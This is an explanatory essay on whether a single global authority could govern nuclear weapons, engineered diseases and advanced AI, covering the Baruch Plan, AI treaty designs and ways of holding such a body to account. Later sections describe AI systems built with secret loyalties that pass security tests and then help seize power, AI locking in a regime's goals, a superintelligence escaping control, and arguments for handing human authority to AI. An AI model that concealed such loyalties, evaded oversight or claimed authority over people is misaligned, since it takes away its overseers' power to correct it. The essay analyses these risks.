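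Honest mistakes can do as much harm as deception. In 2011 a project at Georgetown University suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads hidden in tunnels, and newspapers reported it widely. Critics traced the number to unreliable sources, some of them old internet posts. Even now the Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads is only in the low 600s. The critics could find the mistake because the project had named its sources, which intelligence agencies rarely do.

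## What a single global authority could do that deterrence cannot

Inspectors and satellites can show that a country has broken a limit, but that country still decides whether to stop. Deterrence also leaves the final decisions about a dangerous technology to each government that has it. A single authority would make those decisions for every country. Nick Bostrom calls the strongest form of this a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

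### Many deciders

Suppose each of 200 actors independently has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent, so the combined risk is about 18 per cent a year. Over ten years it reaches 86 per cent. To bring the combined risk down to 0.1 per cent a year, each actor's annual risk would have to fall by a factor of about 200.

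The result depends on the number of actors. Nine nuclear-armed states with the same individual risk would produce a combined risk of only 0.9 per cent a year. The argument therefore matters most for technologies that many countries, companies or laboratories could acquire, such as engineered diseases. It also weakens if the risks overlap, for example because one crisis would involve several countries at once.

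Even well-intentioned people can cause a disaster. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which people who share the same goals judge the evidence differently and the most optimistic of them acts. If 200 laboratories consider the same disastrous experiment, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Threats would not deter that laboratory, because it believes the experiment is safe.

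An authority could remove the capability instead of threatening to punish its use, which is the extreme form of deterrence by denial. If it closed all but five of the laboratories, the combined risk in the first example would fall to 0.5 per cent a year, even if the remaining five were no more careful than before. Fewer laboratories would have fewer accidents, and denying access to a virus would stop even people who don't mind dying from using it.

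But an authority's own errors would affect everyone at once. If separate actors together have an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and only one in 1,000 of those catastrophes is permanent, they pose an existential risk of about 0.018 per cent a year. An authority could also cause a permanent disaster, by approving a technology that kills everyone, for example, or by becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove. If the chance of such a disaster were 0.1 per cent a year, the authority would pose more than five times as much existential risk as the separate actors, even if it prevented every ordinary catastrophe.

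Having many independent decision-makers can also protect humanity. If 20 countries each have an independent 50 per cent chance of adopting a ruinous policy, the chance that all of them adopt it is about one in a million. A world authority with the same judgement would have a 50 per cent chance of imposing it on everyone. The case for an authority is therefore strong where a single failure anywhere could kill everyone, but weak where humanity would survive as long as one country avoided the mistake. This favours a body with power over a few technologies rather than a general world government.

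### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed such a body in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. That January the United Nations had created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led its expert consultants.

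According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants thought that inspections alone would fail. Their report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and reactor that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could keep civilian power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The plan still relied on a balance of power in case the authority collapsed, so it spread the authority's plants among several countries to prevent any one country from being left with all of them.

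Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, explained the advantage of having the authority own all dangerous plants in his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). If countries may run their own dangerous plants, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for. If only the authority may run them, any other such plant is a violation, and inspectors only have to find it. The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it could recognize cheating.

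Baruch made the plan tougher but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of offences ranging from possessing a bomb to running a nuclear project without a licence. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect violators. He warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", since a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

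The two superpowers disagreed about who should give up an advantage first. Truman would not surrender American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Under Baruch's plan, a survey of uranium supplies would come near the start, and the United States would disarm only once the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Countries would also punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto.

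Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the American sequence was unfair. He pointed out that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium. If the talks collapsed after the survey, the United States would know where the Soviet uranium was and would still have its own bombs.

Wallace also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, as did Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council's rules said. They were right about great powers, since an authority weaker than its strongest member can punish that member only by persuading the others to fight. But a ban on vetoes might have stopped a superpower from shielding a smaller ally.

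The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents on Moscow's response. In October, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn had warned him that month that the Soviet position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system.

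At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it. Debate continued into 1948, but the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to OSTI's *international control*.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The world still had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, so control would never again be so easy technically. But the leading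 country also had the most to lose from sharing power at that time, and the same could happen with superintelligence.

### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom argues that protecting civilisation against most of the dangerous technologies he describes would require two new abilities. States would need preventive policing that could stop almost anyone within their borders from causing mass destruction. The world would also need global governance effective enough to stop states from causing it, even when they had strong reasons not to cooperate.

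Neither domestic policing nor global governance is enough alone. Perfect policing at home would not stop a government from starting a war, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. A global authority could order states to watch for home-made weapons, but the states would still need a way to find them. If one person could release a disease that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refuses because it values privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

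His example of extreme policing is a "freedom tag", which everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would record continuously, AI would look for suspicious behaviour, and an officer could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

A global institution could order nuclear disarmament and inspect every country, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case a country cheated. Bostrom adds that if the only aim were to prevent devastation, one superpower strong enough to impose its rules in an emergency would be enough in theory. Most countries would see a great difference between such a superpower and an institution they had agreed to.

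Bostrom does not say whether surveillance or a world government would be desirable overall. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a "single point of failure" that might also grow rigid and lose touch with the public. But waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to kill people with a laboratory's result a week after it was published. Bostrom considers building a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

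The strength of his argument depends on how likely such an invention is. He also suggests more limited measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. These are much easier to justify, because they wouldn't give anyone power over everything else and would reduce the danger from biological weapons that already seem possible.

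### Whether a world state is inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the world will eventually form a world state, a single authority with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, whether or not anyone plans it. In his view, people and groups fight for recognition as equals, while rivalry between states keeps making weapons more destructive. Any arrangement that denies some groups recognition is therefore unstable, and the harm from that instability keeps growing. He expected the world to pass through five stages, from a simple system of states to a world state, perhaps within one or two centuries.

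Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves too little room for human choice, since leaders who can move to the next stage can also refuse to. Wendt answered that people can make real choices even if the system as a whole tends towards one result. Shannon's objection is stronger, because nuclear weapons made great-power war ruinous more than 70 years ago and governments responded with deterrence, which let them live with the weapons without giving up their independence.

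Even if Wendt is right, the world state could come too late. Experts estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.24 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one during a 150-year wait is 30 per cent.

### The danger of the transition

Governments would still have to deter one another while they built a global authority, and building it could make war more likely. A country might attack because it feared losing its weapons before its rival did, or because it expected the authority to favour its enemies.

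Suppose the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 0.24 per cent a year under deterrence and would be 0.05 per cent under a single global authority. If the transition takes 20 years and raises the risk to 1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe during those 20 years is 18 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent under deterrence. The authority would then have to last some 80 years to make up for the danger of creating it. The transition could be well worth the risk if the authority lasted several centuries, but not if it collapsed after 50 years.

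Moving in small steps would help if each side gave up something of similar value at the same time and could take it back if the other cheated. But the authority would not be in control while its members could still take everything back. Countries would probably need to keep some second-strike forces until near the end of the transition, since fear of retaliation would be the main thing stopping a great power from seizing the authority's plants.

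Some countries may refuse to join. Bostrom warns that holdouts can delay an agreement for decades, and that by the time one agrees, another may have changed its mind. Refusing also becomes more tempting as others disarm, because the last country with nuclear weapons would be extremely powerful.

Forcing a nuclear-armed holdout to join could start the war that the authority was meant to prevent. Suppose coercion carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. If leaving the country alone adds a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the accumulated risk would take about a century to reach 10 per cent. If the country is building a superintelligence that might escape control, and the risk is 5 per cent a year, it would take about two years. Force is therefore hard to justify for completing nuclear disarmament but easier to justify against an immediate danger to everyone. But governments that want a war for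 other reasons will also claim that the danger is immediate.

### Designs for AI

Proposals for governing AI differ most in who would decide and what would happen to a country that refused.

| Design | Who decides | Greatest power | What happens to a country that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | Banning large training runs and some research | Sanctions, then possibly sabotage or air strikes |
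| Joint international project | Its member governments | Being the only developer of advanced AI | Members try to stop its own projects |
| Coalition of middle powers | Its members | Withholding equipment for making chips | It loses supplies |
| Manchester Compact | Each government for itself | Setting shared standards | Nothing announced |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors.

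The treaty would also ban research that makes advanced AI easier to build. Without that ban, if efficiency tripled each year as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years and could be built without anyone's approval.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that manages the rules day to day. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and members could still attack its AI projects later. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could change the rules quickly and would reflect where power over AI already lies.

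This proposal would restore, in a stronger form, the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. A challenge inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's consent, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own soil. Each could still rely on its own intelligence agencies. Any member with credible evidence of a violation could also take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power might break that promise if its data centres were attacked.

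Between the United States and China, the treaty would therefore be close to MAIM with inspections and agreed limits. For other countries, it would be a real authority that they could neither outvote nor safely leave. It could greatly reduce the number of projects that might lose control of AI, but it would not remove the danger of war between the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

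A joint international project would build advanced AI as well as stop others from building it. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It resembles Baruch's authority, which was also supposed to lead the field it policed. Member governments would formally hold the power, but much of it would go to the scientists who understood the system and to the country that hosted the computers, which could seize them. A single project would end the race, but one wrong judgement about safety could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues would consider a globally monitored project only later, as part of a cautious end to the halt, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

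Middle powers could try to impose limits without waiting for the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply anyone who rejected inspections. This would give smaller countries influence without a military threat. But it would work slowly, because existing chips would keep running for years. The members would also lose a lot of business, and Washington could press them to give up, partly because ASML's machines contain American parts.

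Britain's proposal is much weaker. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

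The announcement names no body to enforce any of this, and the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Britain would probably gain the most influence at first, since its AI Security Institute tests advanced models and is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That makes it harder for Britain to ask other countries for binding rules.

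The compact would leave every government and company free to make its own decisions, but it could make each of them more careful. If it halved the risk from each of the 200 actors in the earlier example, their combined risk would fall from 18 to about 10 per cent a year. That would be a large improvement, but the remaining risk would still be far too high to live with for long.

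## How a single authority could be held to account

To stop every laboratory and government from causing a catastrophe, an authority would have to watch nearly everyone and overpower anyone who resisted. It could use the same powers against people who wanted to abolish it. If it became a tyranny that nobody could remove, that would be an existential catastrophe, even if the authority had prevented all the others.

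### How long a world tyranny might last

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian government, one that tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives, will take over the world within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He repeated this estimate on the economics website Econlib (2008). He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, but at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

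In a 2005 preview of the chapter on Econlib, Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China relaxed its controls after Mao died, and Hitler's Reich lost a war within thirteen years. He asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether these three cases were accidents.

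*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have fallen. A world government would face no foreign armies. Better surveillance would make resistance harder, and a ruler who could leave instructions to loyal machines would have less trouble with succession. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. If technology cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

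Caplan's figures are guesses, but they imply that going from many countries to one would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. To make up for this, a world government would have to remove at least that much existential risk from other sources. Preventing nuclear war would not be enough, since the estimates of its existential risk add up to between 0.05 and 10 per cent over ten centuries. Engineered diseases or superintelligence might be dangerous enough. This requirement is somewhat too strict, because humanity might still recover from a tyranny that ended after a thousand years.

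### Seizing power with AI

A coup usually needs the help of many people, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass security tests and later help their maker seize power. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to an AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking.

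A single authority over AI would be especially vulnerable to such a coup, because it would control the best systems and outsiders would have no comparable systems to help them detect or resist a takeover. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties, sharing advanced systems among several parties, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. Sharing advanced systems would conflict with the authority's purpose of limiting who has access to dangerous AI. Several governments could reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by using one system on the same guarded computers.

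AI could also keep a regime going after its founders die. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could store a detailed description of an institution's goals, copy it without errors and pursue those goals for millions of years. This assumes AI that reliably keeps the goals its makers chose, which nobody yet knows how to build. Solving that problem would make AI much safer, but it would also make permanent tyranny easier.

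### Narrow powers and worse alternatives

Defenders of an authority can reply that it need not govern everything. A body that only licensed DNA synthesis machines would have no army and no power to tax. Its member countries would stay independent and could stop funding it. This is a good answer to Caplan, whose 25 per cent estimate applies to a world with only one country.

The scope of a mandate depends on the technology. Guarding the last stocks of smallpox affects a few laboratories, but controlling advanced AI could mean controlling almost everything if AI came to do most research, policing and military planning. Officials may also have honest reasons to ask for more power, for example if better algorithms make a limit on chips inadequate. A mandate should therefore lapse every few years unless the members renew it, and widening it should require more votes than renewing it.

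The other reply is that having no authority would be worse, because extinction is permanent, while tyrannies sometimes end. The existential risk an authority adds is the chance that it becomes abusive multiplied by the chance that nobody can then remove it. If the chance of abuse is 20 per cent over a century and removal works half the time, the authority adds a 10 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. If removal works 95 per cent of the time, it adds 1 per cent. A 10 per cent risk would be far too high to accept for preventing nuclear war, but worth accepting if the alternative were a 50 per cent chance that some technology would kill everyone.

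### The parts of accountability

Accountability has five parts. Known rules set out in advance what the authority may do. Disclosure requires it to reveal what it has done, and review lets someone independent judge whether it kept to the rules. Sanction punishes those responsible for breaking them, and removal lets others dismiss the officials or abolish the body. Without sanction or removal, the authority would still be a tyranny even if it published every order and lost every court case, because nobody could make it obey or dismiss it.

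The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, fails in nearly the opposite way from the American president's power to order a nuclear launch.

| Part | IAEA and UN Security Council | President's power to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Published treaties and agreements | Orders must be lawful, but the limits are vague |
| Disclosure | Regular reports to member governments | None required before a launch |
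| Review | A board of 35 governments | Advisers, who have no veto |
| Sanction | Security Council penalties, which any of five countries can veto | Impeachment, after the event |
| Removal | Fixed terms for the IAEA's head; permanent Council members can block their own removal | Elections and emergency procedures, all slower than a launch |

### The IAEA and the Security Council

The IAEA can find a violation but can do little about it. In 1993 its board reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking the country's inspection agreement. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the Council imposed sanctions only after the country tested a bomb in 2006.

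Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can also protect a violator by ending the scrutiny. In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The five are even harder to hold to account for their own conduct. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises them as nuclear powers, so inspectors see only the civilian sites that these states volunteer. Each can also veto penalties against itself, and all five must ratify any change to the UN Charter.

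The IAEA is fairly accountable, since governments choose its head for four-year terms and fund it. But it is easy to control partly because it has no force of its own. The power to remove officials can also make inspectors depend on the strongest member. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, who ran the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. An authority's head should therefore be removable, but only by a large majority and for reasons already listed in its rules.

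### One person's power to launch

The American president can order a nuclear strike "even if every adviser in the room is against it" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Next Nuclear Age*). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this power largely to policy tradition. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a document that left the use of atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

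In *Who can start nuclear war*, Dumbacher explains that the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, like later reforms, was meant to keep rogue commanders, or mistakes in silos and submarines, from starting a war. It also gives the decision to someone voters can vote out. But it offers no protection from a president who is reckless, ill or wrong. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who worked on national security in the Clinton White House, object to it in *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons*. They begin with a message that President Trump posted on 7 April 2026: "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again."

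Removing a president takes far too long to help in a crisis, because land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes of an order. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend a president they consider unfit, but that would take hours at best, and impeachment takes weeks.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could worsen a leader's judgement by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. Slovic, a psychologist, is known for research on "psychic numbing", in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of lives at stake. If only one person decides, nobody else has the authority to correct an error of judgement. In the case of the Chinese ship, by contrast, officials had time to check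 the false report and call off the operation.

Requiring a second person's consent would add little risk before a first strike, because the United States would choose when to launch. It would be riskier after an attack, because an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing either person. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a compromise for orders to use nuclear weapons first, in which the defence secretary would confirm that the order was genuine and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. But a president can dismiss both officials, so neither is fully independent.

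### Dividing the keys

An authority could divide its most dangerous powers among several people. For example, it could have nine key holders, any five of whom can approve an action such as shutting down a country's data centres. If the holders behave independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt enough to support misuse, the chance that at least five are corrupt is the sum of C(9, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(9−*k*) for *k* from 5 to 9, or about 0.09 per cent. Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders from nine. If each holder also has a 20 per cent chance of obstructing action when it is needed, the same sum with 0.2 and 0.8 in place of 0.1 and 0.9 gives the chance that at least five obstruct it and the action fails, which is about 2 per cent.

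| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that needed action fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 10% | 20% |
| 3 of 9 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | One in a billion | 87% |

Requiring five of nine keyholders to agree makes both misuse and failure to act much less likely than leaving the decision to one person. Requiring all nine to agree almost eliminates misuse but usually prevents action. Vetoes create the same problem. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members independently vetoed 20 per cent of needed actions, together they would block 67 per cent.

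These figures depend on the holders being independent. If the holders always acted alike, nine would be no safer than one. Suppose each holder still has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, but half of that comes from the chance that one government takes control of the appointments and corrupts all nine. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.09 per cent to about 5 per cent. If half of each holder's 20 per cent chance of obstruction also comes from a shared cause, such as a communications failure, the chance that needed action fails rises from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent.

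Rival countries should therefore choose the holders by different methods, and the holders should not all rely on the same intelligence or AI. Nine honest people who read the same misleading summary could easily make the same mistake. Whoever designs and maintains the locks also needs oversight, since a hidden flaw could open every lock.

Even with independent holders, misuse remains possible over centuries. If nine new holders faced the same temptation every year, with a 0.09 per cent chance of misuse each time, the chance of at least one misuse in a thousand years would be 59 per cent. The rules also have to make misuse reversible, for example by having every emergency order expire within weeks unless a new group of holders renews it.

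### Mutual restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security means avoiding both anarchy, where nobody restrains the strong, and hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. As the reach of weapons has grown, the area within which people need protection from both has expanded to the whole world. He concludes that a world government is necessary, but one whose members restrain one another.

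Deudney's main example is the early United States. The states kept their own militias, while Congress, the president and the courts could check one another. A nuclear version would rely on strong arms-control institutions to keep any country from attacking quickly, without creating a world army.

Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts Deudney's view with that of a "Weberian" school, named after the sociologist Max Weber. This school holds that only an authoritative world state can solve the problem. American history gives the Weberians some support. The states' mutual restraint broke down in 1861, and the civil war that followed killed at least 600,000 people.

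Deudney's system of mutual restraint could break up, while a world state could become a tyranny that nobody can escape. People can recover from a break-up if the weapons then available cannot destroy civilisation. Mutual restraint is therefore the better choice for nuclear weapons, provided countries have dismantled most of them and would need years to rebuild. It is much less suitable for a technology that would let one breakaway laboratory kill everyone within weeks.

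Governments could share control of AI in a similar way. They would put most of the world's advanced chips in a few guarded sites, and a joint body would decide which projects could run there. Each member could also halt the work if the joint body broke its own rules. Like the Baruch Plan's nuclear plants, the sites would have to be in several countries.

Giving every member an off switch protects against tyranny but makes obstruction easier. If 20 members each had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of stopping the work without good reason, the chance of at least one needless halt each year would be 64 per cent. A halt could lapse after 30 days unless a majority extended it, so that a single country could raise the alarm but not block the work indefinitely. Needless halts to AI development would do limited harm, but the switch should not also shut down AI that runs hospitals or power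 grids.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to decide how fast AI should advance. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of national governments and AI companies. Such assemblies usually choose members by lot, which makes the members hard to bribe in advance. But this one could not enforce its decisions unless governments agreed to obey them.

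### Whether an AI should hold such authority

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026).

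Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and argue that once an AI prevents disasters better than any person can, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. Others see a handover as the lesser evil. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who would prefer another outcome but considers rule by a benevolent AI much better than everyone dying. An AI might also protect privacy better than human police, since it could look for weapons development without any official reading people's messages.

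Opponents say that people should govern themselves even if an AI would govern more efficiently. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote MAIM and now heads AI at Meta, also spoke against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Mills notes that Amodei had earlier spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

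The leaders' stated positions are therefore closer than their quarrel suggests. The harder problem is that delegating many separate tasks can amount to handing over government. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could then keep every formal power over AI but be unable to judge when to use it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that no one has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that the only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover is not to build it.

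If people can understand an AI's decisions, overrule them and switch it off, they can hold it to account much as they would an official. Otherwise, they have to rely on its goals having been right from the start. Giving the nine keys to nine copies of the same AI would not help, because the copies would all share the same flaws. The AI would also never have to die, so people could not count on the kind of change that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao.
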